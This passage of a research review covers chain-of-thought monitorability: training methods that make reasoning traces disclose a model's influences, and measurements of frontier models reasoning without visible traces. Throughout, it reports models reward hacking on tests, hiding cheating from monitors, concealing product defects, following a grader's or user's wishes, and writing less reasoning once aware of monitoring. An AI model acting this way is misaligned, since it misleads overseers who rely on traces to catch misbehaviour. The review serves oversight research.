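The gap is positive when a model follows the grader and negative when it follows the developer. Over part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. In a test where the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

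Højmark and colleagues did not use traces as the measure because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Sometimes the belief does appear in the trace. In one case, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned in its trace that it should give an even number, and answered 4. This fits Yan and Hewitt's observation that models discuss what is in their prompts.

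Silent learning was unusually easy in Yan and Hewitt's setting because one fixed habit earned the reward on every prompt. Frontier training mixes many tasks with different flaws, so a model that exploits them has to work out which flaw applies. It may do some of that work in its trace, which is also where o3 referred to "watchers" and a "scoreboard". Yan and Hewitt's paired design could test this by varying the misspecified reward from prompt to prompt.

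## Changing the training so that the trace carries the answer

Reward-description training makes traces more informative by showing the model a description of its reward. Other methods change the reward or the update so that the model is less able to reach its answer without the trace. Jia and colleagues keep the ordinary reward and change how the model learns from it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a training stage that rewards traces that are informative about the model's output. Fu and colleagues train models to disclose influences that the researchers planted in the prompt. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards traces that let a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question.

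| Method | What training reinforces | Labels and helper models | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Right answers, as before | Only the usual answer checker | No loss on mathematics |
| *Monitorability Is Trainable* | Traces that predict the model's own output | None | Little change in undegraded models |
| Fu and colleagues | Traces that disclose a planted influence on the output | Labelled pairs of prompts, a judge or screening model | Not part of the main results |
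| Hase and Potts | Traces that let another model predict the answer to a changed question | Pairs of questions, a simulator model | Loss of 1 to 2 points |

### Measuring where an answer comes from

Jia and colleagues wanted measures of faithfulness that work on any task, without a planted hint. For sufficiency, a separate reference model reads only the trace, and the score is its remaining uncertainty about the answer. For completeness and necessity, they use gradients. Let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the embedding of token t, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It indicates how strongly a tiny change to that token would affect the probability of the answer. Then

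direct effect = (sum of g_t over the question) / (sum over question, trace and answer)

necessity = (sum of g_t over the trace) / (sum over question, trace and answer)

If the question accounts for 30 units of gradient, the trace for 60 and the answer for 10, the direct effect is 0.3 and the necessity is 0.6. A faithful trace should have a low direct effect and high necessity. Both scores depend on length, since a longer trace has more tokens to add up.

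To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four frontier models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that 89.4% of Qwen's traces did, compared with 54.3% of the DeepSeek model's. Qwen's traces were also more faithful by the entropy and gradient measures.

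A more obvious measure of necessity is how far the answer distribution moves, in KL divergence, when the trace is hidden from the answer tokens. This measure ranked the two models in the wrong order. Qwen's answers moved less, although its traces were more candid. This may be because a model can use its trace even when it could answer without it. The comparison shows that the hiding test can mislead, but it is weak evidence for the other measures, because each had an even chance of ranking only two models correctly.

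### Four changes to the update

Once a checker has scored the answers, GRPO recalculates the probabilities of the tokens to work out how to adjust the weights. Jia and colleagues change only this last calculation, in one of four ways:

- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the question, so the update has to predict the answer from the trace.
- The gradient mask leaves the question in view for the calculation but blocks the learning signal along the path from question to answer, so training does not directly strengthen that path.
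- CoT Gradient lets only the token positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight changes.
- FACT (faithfulness-adversarial CoT training) shifts the model's internal representation of the question in a direction that increases the loss, then updates the model on the shifted version. Details of the question become a less dependable basis for the answer.

Unlike Markovian training, these methods keep the question in the model's context when people use the model. They also leave an indirect route from the question to the answer, which Markovian training closes. The trace tokens can still attend to the question, so their activations can carry information about a hint that the words never mention, and the answer tokens can attend to those activations.

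The first test trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the arithmetic problems whose hints are right 75% of the time. Following every hint gives about 75% accuracy, and ordinary reinforcement learning and most of the interventions levelled off near there. CoT Gradient did much better than the rest on problems with wrong hints, so it reduced the model's reliance on the hint. All four interventions substantially raised the share of traces that contained the hint's value. This is a lenient test of disclosure, because a trace that ends with the hinted answer contains the value even if it never mentions the hint.

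Jia and colleagues also changed the hint's value, either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how far each change shifted the answer distribution. Their score is

(shift from changing the trace − shift from changing the prompt) / (sum of the two shifts)

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the score became increasingly negative, meaning that the answer followed the prompt more than the trace. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the score stayed near or above zero, so those models' answers depended more on the number in the trace than they did under ordinary reinforcement learning. However, that number may have been in the closing line rather than in a reasoning step.

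In the second test, larger Gemma 3 models repaired faulty programs, and the reward counted only tests that the model could see. The models learned to write lookup tables that return the expected output for each visible test. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests under every method, but only about 32% of the hidden ones. None of the interventions stopped the cheating. The lookup table almost never appeared in the traces after ordinary training, and the gradient mask was no better. It appeared much more often with the update mask, FACT and especially CoT Gradient. In the examples that Jia and colleagues print, the model lists some vague edge cases in the trace and then writes out the table. A monitor can catch this easily, but the trace contains a draft of the program, not a stated intention to cheat.

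The third test is the most informative, because training contained no hints. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and then inserted wrong hints into 1,000 others. They tested only CoT Gradient, because the two masks need memory that grows with the square of the text's length. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate without hints as the one trained ordinarily, and the two followed wrong hints about equally often. During ordinary training, traces that followed a hint became less and less likely to mention it. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit mentions stayed stable, and the rate of looser, implicit ones levelled off at about 90%.

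### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Conditional mutual information measures how much a trace z tells a reader about the model's output o beyond what the question x already does:

I(o;z|x) = H(o|x) − H(o|x,z)

The first term is the uncertainty about the output for someone who knows only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after they read the trace. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that this quantity limits how much reading the trace can improve a monitor's accuracy. Let v be a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Even the best monitor gains at most √(2 · I(v;z|x)) in accuracy from reading the trace as well as the question. If the trace carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most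 20 percentage points.

GRPO already samples a group of n traces for each question, so the reward can compare them. It asks how much likelier the output is after its own trace than after the group's traces on average:

r = (1/|o|) [log π(o|x,z) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o|x,z_k))]

where |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose the model writes four traces, and an output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so before dividing by length the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output has probability 0.8 after all four, the reward is 0, because it made no difference which trace the model wrote. LaTRO's likelihood reward would be the same in both cases. It also needs a reference answer, whereas this reward applies to whatever the model itself produced, right or wrong.

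*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses this reward without one for correct answers, and makes two additions. It caps the reward at the group's 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also limits how far the output distribution after a given trace, π(o|x,z), may move from the starting model's, measured by χ² (chi-squared) divergence, an alternative to KL divergence. This limit is necessary because mutual information doesn't depend on what the traces mean. If a model cheated after every honest-looking trace and wrote honest code after every trace that announced a cheat, its traces would still predict its behaviour perfectly. The limit discourages the model from giving existing traces new meanings.

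The paper distinguishes two ways such training can work. In revelation, the model keeps its strategy and writes traces that show it. In replacement, the model writes different traces, which lead to different behaviour.

The researchers tried the method on three models whose traces had become less informative, including GPT-OSS-120B after training with a length penalty. For this model, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. Accuracy on AIME, which the length penalty had cut from 77.9% to 58.8%, rose to 64.2%.

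The second was the Qwen2.5-7B model mentioned earlier, which had learned to hide its cheating on programming tests. The third was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B. It had trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor that might have it shut down for reasoning about concealment.

| | Degraded model | After the new training | After a reward for length |
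|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Programs that pass all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Defects that the model denies | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |

The length reward produced the fewest denials mainly because the model trained with it refused to answer 67% of the time. In the programming task, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9% under the new training. Without the χ² limit, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%), but false alarms rose to 20.1% and only 20.7% of programs passed all tests.

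Most of the improvement in programming came from replacing the old model's traces with the new model's. When the old model worked from its own traces, 12.0% of its programs passed all tests. When the researchers gave it the new model's traces, 47.6% passed, close to the 48.2% that passed when the new model wrote the code. The old model could already turn honest reasoning into honest code, but it rarely wrote honest reasoning itself.

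This points to a limit of the method. A trace cannot be informative about a property that never varies. After misspecified training in Yan and Hewitt's word-limit task, every output was too long, so a trace that disclosed the excess would earn nothing for doing so. The reward can also rise for reasons that do not matter to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues split it into two parts:

I(o;z|x) = I(v;z|x) + I(o;z|x,v)

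The first part is information about the property the monitor looks for, and the second is information about everything else in the output, including its wording. Training can increase the second without changing the first.

### Longer traces and copied answers

A model can easily make its trace more informative by writing more or by copying the output into it. In the table, rewarding length was not enough in programming or customer support, though it did about as well as the new method in recovery from the length penalty. The researchers also compared programming traces of 61 to 150 tokens from before and after training, and the monitor caught 2.1% of the cheating in the old ones and 32.0% in the new. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the average trace shrank from 482 to 429 tokens, yet a monitor that read partial traces became better at predicting whether the response would be safe.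 Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

In programming, 34.7% of the new traces contained text copied from the program. Deleting the copies lowered the monitor's detection rate only from 37.4% to 35.6%. Among traces that had no copies to begin with, the rate was 27.3%, compared with 1.4% for the old model. Copying therefore explains little of that gain. The check is weaker for GPQA and AIME, where the detector counts only the complete final response, including its formatting, as a copy, so it misses traces that state the answer in other words.

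To see which kind of trace earns the most reward, the researchers edited traces for 50 GPQA questions and scored each version in thousandths of a nat per output token. The original reasoning scored 100.1, the answer alone scored 102.7, and the reasoning followed by the answer scored 105.1. Replacing the reasoning with the answer would therefore raise the model's reward only very slightly. If the model keeps reasoning in its traces, the likely cause is habit from earlier training, which is also the researchers' hypothesis.

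### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

Mutual-information training doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what a monitor should look for, whereas Fu and colleagues start from a list of known influences. They built pairs of prompts, one plain and the other with a missing piece of evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to underperform or an incentive to deceive added to it. They then trained separate copies of each model in three ways.

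- In supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model receives private instructions to explain how it uses or rejects the addition. Another model screens the resulting traces, and the trained copy learns to write them without the instructions.
- In reinforcement learning, a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model judges separately whether the output does what the addition encourages and whether the trace gives the addition as the reason. The reward is 4 if both are true, −2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.
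- In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own traces. The frozen copy, with the private instructions in view, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the model learns to match a mixture of these probabilities and those assigned without the instructions.

Fu and colleagues tested three models of 4 to 24 billion parameters on 12 tasks from a benchmark called MonitorBench, with three different monitors. Across the 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, the score based on the upper bound on detection rose in all 27, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. The largest gain was for Mistral Small after reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor. Its upper-bound score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 and its lower-bound score from 36.6 to 61.6. Qwen3.5-9B gained about six points at most and sometimes almost nothing, and scores on several individual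 tasks fell markedly.

The reinforcement learning reward can have the unwelcome side effect of encouraging a model to follow the addition. If a model that follows the addition discloses this with probability d, its average reward for following is 4d − 2(1 − d) = 6d − 2, while quietly ignoring the addition earns 0. Once the model discloses more than a third of the time, it earns more by following, even if that means giving a wrong answer on purpose or misleading a customer. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a product manager has to advertise a VPN app that secretly collects user data. The original model rejected the deception in its trace, but its answer still promoted the app's privacy. After training, the model admitted in its traces that the reason was downloads or promotion, and its answers were as deceptive as before.

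Hase and Potts reward a model for being predictable from its trace, regardless of whether it follows or resists a cue in the question, such as a user's opinion. After the model answers, a second language model, the simulator, reads the question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace to say that the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts to get the simulator to predict correctly. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

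On a set of logical-entailment questions, this raised the share of GPT-OSS-120B's cue-driven answers that a monitor caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In another test, a user asked whether it had been wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it hadn't. In its trace, the trained model concluded that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the answer the user wanted.

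Rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning with the same reward. It reached a given level of monitorability in about two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On cues that had not appeared in training, the monitor's score (the geometric mean of its detection rate and its accuracy on uninfluenced answers) was 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged. The rewritten traces share a weakness with those of answer-aware samplers. The model writes them when the answer already exists, so they can report the influence correctly without describing how it produced the answer.

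### When trace and answer rewards conflict

A model rewarded for disclosure in its trace loses little by disclosing if nothing else penalises the disclosure. Anwar and colleagues studied a case where the training did penalise it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems with the flawed checker that accepts any negative number, and added a reward from a monitor for traces without signs of cheating. The model learned to write working that looked genuine and then give a negative answer, which earned both rewards.

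Suppose honest work passes 10% of the time, cheating always passes, a pass earns 1, and the monitor deducts 1 for visible cheating. Honest work then earns 0.1 on average, open cheating earns 0, and hidden cheating earns 1, so the reward favors hidden cheating. When Anwar and colleagues added the mutual-information reward, the model cheated less and its traces became more transparent. High mutual information does not guarantee this outcome. If a model always puts a minus sign in front of the number its trace arrives at, the trace determines the output perfectly, but a monitor without that rule will predict a positive number.

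They also compared the mutual-information reward with one based on the true labels, which is 1 when the monitor's verdict on the trace is correct and −1 when it is wrong. The mutual-information reward could preserve monitorability about as well without labels.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a conflict can arise even if nobody scores the trace. In the earlier example of a grader that rejects outputs which mention a plan to cheat, traces that stated the plan succeeded 70% of the time and other traces 95%. With plain expected reward, training would favour the candid traces only if a bonus for disclosure exceeded a quarter of the reward for an accepted output. Jia and colleagues' interventions don't change the reward, so a developer could combine them with such a bonus.

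### Whether a rewarded score still measures faithfulness

A score that tracks faithfulness in ordinary traces may stop doing so once training rewards it, because the model can find other ways to raise the score. This happened in the Gemma experiment, where rewarding causal importance left less information in the traces. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the problem more broadly in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They sampled several traces per question, scored them with one measure of faithfulness, and trained three models to prefer the best-scoring trace, in some runs by contrasting it with the worst. Then they checked whether the other measures had improved too.

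Four of the measures alter the trace, by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing its first part or replacing it with filler, and then check the effect on the answer. Training on one of these measures raised the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and in 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training on one had no systematic effect on the others, about 36 of 72 would rise by chance. The four measures are therefore somewhat related, but a gain on one is poor evidence of a gain on the rest.

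Training on another kind of measure improved the other measures more reliably, in 47 of 55 cases. It checks whether the answer changes after the model is made to unlearn the knowledge used in one step of the trace. Sun and colleagues conclude that this measure is the better training target, though it can only test knowledge stated in the trace and cannot detect influences the trace leaves out.

The objection applies least to the work of Jia and colleagues, because they never reward the model for scoring well on their measures. But their gradient measures only estimate how the answer would respond to tiny changes in each token's embedding, so the model's mentions of unfamiliar hints on the mathematics problems are better evidence than its scores on those measures.

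*Monitorability Is Trainable* gives the most extensive reply. Besides the checks for length and copying, the researchers measured causal importance, which they had not rewarded, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each output matched the conclusion or plan in its trace. In programming, causal importance rose from 0.022 to 0.135 nats, and the share of outputs judged to match rose from 6.8% to 78.6%. The old model often described a general algorithm and then wrote a program that only worked for the visible tests. Both measures also rose in customer support.

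On three sets of harmful requests, however, monitors became more accurate even though the causal importance of the traces did not rise. The traces instead contained fewer misleading plans. Among partial HarmBench traces that led to a safe answer, the share that expressed a plan to comply with the request fell from 69% to 24%.

Fu and colleagues make no claim about faithfulness and state that their scores cannot establish it. Three monitors that were not used in the reinforcement learning mostly agreed, which they offer as evidence that the gains are not specific to one judge. They did not test whether the models could still hide an influence when instructed to.

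Hase and Potts found that their gains carried over to cues and datasets outside the training set, but not to every kind of influence. Generic changes to a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, raised the simulator's accuracy by only about two points at best, and on two of the four datasets that gain came from more consistent answers, not better traces. The gains also largely failed to carry over to cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the monitor's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues that opposed one. Hase and Potts connect this with language models' known difficulty with negation. The gap also suggests that the model had learned to mention recommendations rather than to report its influences in general, which should have helped with both kinds of cue.

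## How much frontier models can work out without writing it down

Training on answers rewards a model for using its trace only if the trace improves the answer. If the model answers correctly with probability d without a trace and w after a useful one, the useful trace adds w − d to the expected reward. When w is 95%, the gain is 90 percentage points if d is 5%, but only 5 points if d is 90%.

GRPO's rescaling makes up for little of this. If half of a model's traces are useful and the rest are empty, the useful ones have an average advantage of 0.90 in the first case and about 0.09 in the second. In the second case, a length penalty that subtracts 0.06 more from a useful trace than from an empty one is enough to make the empty trace the better choice.

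A high d removes most of the reward for using the trace, but it doesn't force a model to bypass it. In 2026, several groups measured how much frontier models can work out without writing it down, and found that this ability had grown quickly.

### Answers with no written steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, gave models mathematics problems to solve without written working. It measured each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that take such a student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The best earlier model solved problems that take about 6 minutes. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026),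 concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a less precise figure from a wider range of tasks. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Astra solved so much of the test suite that its horizon was hard to estimate. The estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier AISI estimate, from mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had saturated lowers the estimate to 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because this excludes the tasks Astra does best.

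Even the low end of this range is higher than the same researchers had expected so soon. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that trace-free horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Human solving time is an awkward measure of hidden reasoning, because a student spends part of the 40 minutes on arithmetic and false starts, and a model that recognises a standard trick may skip most of that work. Tasks in which each step depends on the previous result are a better test. For example, to say who was prime minister of Britain when the author of *Emma* was born, a model has to find the author, then her date of birth, then the prime minister.

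Astra also improved clearly on tasks of this kind, including chains of look-ups, causal reasoning and puzzles. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compares it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that require several such steps. Sol did badly on every problem in a set chosen to be instructive, while Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. Because the problems were selected this way, the results don't give a general success rate, but they do show that Astra's gains are uneven.

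These tests measure what a model can do without a trace, but a model that can find an answer that way may still work it out in writing when it has the chance. The tests may also understate how much reasoning a model can hide, because each token of a trace gives the model extra computation, which it could use for reasoning that never appears in the text.

### Better prediction and deeper networks

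OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It uses how well a model reasons without a trace, and how well it can control its trace when asked to, as indicators of monitorability. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace.

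Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering this number is the main aim of pretraining.

A plausible reason for the link is that people leave out most of their working when they write. A textbook might include "it follows that x = 7" and leave the algebra to the reader. To predict the 7, a model must do the algebra in its layers, because the steps aren't on the page. Pretraining on such text trains the model to answer directly, because it raises the probability of an answer given a question with no trace between them.

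Like OpenAI, the pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026) finds that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with how well models fine-tuned from it perform without a reasoning trace. Draganover collects the evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, credits OpenAI with publishing this relationship for its own models, and asks the other leading developers to do the same.

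A correlation across models can't isolate the effect of perplexity, since models with lower perplexity are usually also larger and trained on more data. This hardly matters for a forecast, because developers improve all three together. It matters more to a developer who wants a capable model that still relies on its trace. One option, which OpenAI described in 2025, is to trade model size for reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one on a task and be easier to monitor.

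A model's architecture can further increase how much it can work out without writing it down. Draganover notes that press reports describe Astra as a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. A result computed in a late layer can therefore return to an early layer without being written. This weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of steps must pass through the trace.

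A 60-layer model that runs its layers four times can take 240 sequential steps per token instead of 60. Written reasoning allows far more, since an ordinary 60-layer model can take up to 60,000 steps over a 1,000-token trace. A fixed number of loops therefore lets a model work out more before it needs to write, but doesn't remove that need. If the number of loops could grow with the difficulty of the problem, the model might never need to write.

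### Reasoning in vectors

Other designs drop the words altogether. Coconut, an early example, takes the model's final internal state and feeds it back in as the next input, so that a chain of vectors replaces the chain of tokens. The chain can be as long as the developer likes. In its simplest form, training maximises

log p(y | x, z₁, …, z_K)

where each z is now a list of numbers instead of a piece of text. The objective is almost the same as before, but the readable prior that written traces inherit from human text has gone.

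*ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variational bound to restore part of the connection between latent vectors and written reasoning. It divides a written solution into K segments and trains one vector for each. Each vector must help predict the answer and make the words of its segment likely. A KL penalty also keeps the vector close to a distribution computed from an image of that segment. In use, the model produces the vectors instead of the written solution steps, and there are far fewer vectors than the words they replace.

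One could try to decode such vectors into words, since the model was trained to predict the words from them. But a vector can also hold other information that the answer may depend on. Wang, Liu and colleagues designed the method to make reasoning shorter and more accurate, not to help with oversight. They report that earlier vector methods, including Coconut, CODI and CoLaR, were much less accurate than written reasoning. That lower accuracy gave developers a practical reason to keep the text.

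### Controlling the trace on request

OpenAI's other indicator concerns models that do write a trace. A model that can leave out a topic when asked might also be able to leave out a plan that a monitor is looking for. In March 2026 the evidence was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each combine an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase letters or to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome".

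The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a wider range for the accompanying paper, up to 36.1%. Models often wrote in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly.

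Larger open models had more control over their reasoning traces, while longer reasoning and further training reduced it. The control score of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that this control was then unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring.

Some of this decline may come from length alone. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking the instruction in every 100 words, it will comply throughout a 1,000-word trace 90% of the time, but throughout a 30,000-word trace only 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning often lengthens traces, so the score can fall even if the model's chance of breaking the instruction per 100 words stays the same. A better model, with only a 0.1% chance per 100 words, would comply throughout the 30,000-word trace 74% of the time.

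OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. The March result for reinforcement learning was different, but it came from one small model trained on mathematics, where the reward never depended on following style instructions. Frontier training includes many tasks that do reward following instructions, and that habit may carry over to the trace. Model-generated data could have a similar effect by giving a model many traces to imitate, but both explanations are guesses.

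The low scores from March are still valid for the models of that time, but the hope that more reinforcement learning would keep scores low no longer holds. The forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a passage, apparently from OpenAI, that describes Astra as better at controlling its trace than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in it. 凤凰网 reports that AISI also found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The finding applies to models explicitly instructed to leave content out, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do so in ordinary use.

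Control has not risen consistently with each generation. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model as of October, although nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark did not exist yet. Gemini models have generally had more control than OpenAI's, so the training recipe seems to matter as well as the model's ability.

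OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Control is the less direct proxy, because a model that has the skill to conceal its reasoning may never use it, and leaving out a hint it had no reason to mention takes no such skill. The March tasks also measure how well a model obeys a user, whereas the main concern is that a model will hide something on its own initiative.

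The two abilities can reinforce each other. 凤凰网 reports that in OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored. A model can write less without the careful wording that CoT-Control tests, and it loses little performance if it can do the work without the text.

### Which kind of training is responsible

Pretraining and architecture are the best-supported explanations for the growth in trace-free reasoning. OpenAI identifies both as causes, and a base model's perplexity, which is fixed before any training on answers begins, predicts trace-free ability. But that ability is measured in models after further training, so the correlation doesn't rule out a contribution from that training. Answer-based training also does little to favor written reasoning once the model can reach the answer directly. It can also strengthen direct reasoning, as it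 did in the small models that Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained to solve puzzles without a trace.

Answer-based training reduced control in OLMo-3, but OpenAI later found that it can increase control. Model-generated data is harder to classify because it may pass on the effects of the earlier model's training.

Direct pressure on the trace has a clearer effect. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run in which the reward could depend on the trace. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in relative terms, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the trace was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so Google attributes the fall in mentions to pressure on the trace.

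This is some of the best evidence that rewarding answers alone doesn't have to reduce disclosure, but it isn't evidence that disclosure kept pace with cheating. If hacks had also become 26% more common in the comparison run while the number of traces mentioning them stayed the same, every 100 hacks at the start, 89 of them disclosed, would have become 126 at the end, still with 89 disclosed. The undisclosed share would have risen from 11% to about 29%.

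OpenAI acknowledges the decline in Astra in the model's system card, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage saying that the company takes the decrease "very seriously". Outsiders can't attribute the decline to any one cause, because Astra probably differs from its predecessors in its pretraining, training data and reinforcement learning, as well as its reported loops. A developer could separate these causes by training versions of one model that differ in a single respect.

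Outsiders depend on what developers disclose. Partly for this reason, Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the European Union's code of practice, this information goes in a report to the EU's AI Office.

### Whether long tasks still need a trace

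The usual reply is that what models can work out without a trace matters less than it seems, because the dangerous tasks are long and hard. Viteri and colleagues relied on the same argument for Markovian traces. Good evidence from weaker models supports it. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise?* describes a replication across eleven models of an effect first reported by Emmons and colleagues. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when using a hint required real computation, that computation appeared in the trace.

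Much of this reply still holds given the measurements of Astra. A 50% horizon of 40 minutes means that the model fails on half of the problems of that length, so it can answer reliably only on shorter ones. Many tasks that people give to agents take hours or days. AISI also still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

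But whether a hint counts as simple depends on the model. Astra may need no written working to decode a hint that took a 2025 model a paragraph. The limit on what models can work out without writing it down rose from about 6 minutes to about 40 between the earlier models AISI tested and Astra, so a monitoring scheme that relies on written computation has to be rechecked for each new model.

The length of a task is also a poor guide to what the trace will contain. An agent that spends a day on a programming job needs to carry information from one step to the next, but it can keep much of it in its files and tool output. Each decision may be short enough to make without writing anything. The trace could then show hours of necessary work on the program but omit a decision to weaken one of its tests, because that decision took the model only the equivalent of a minute's thought.
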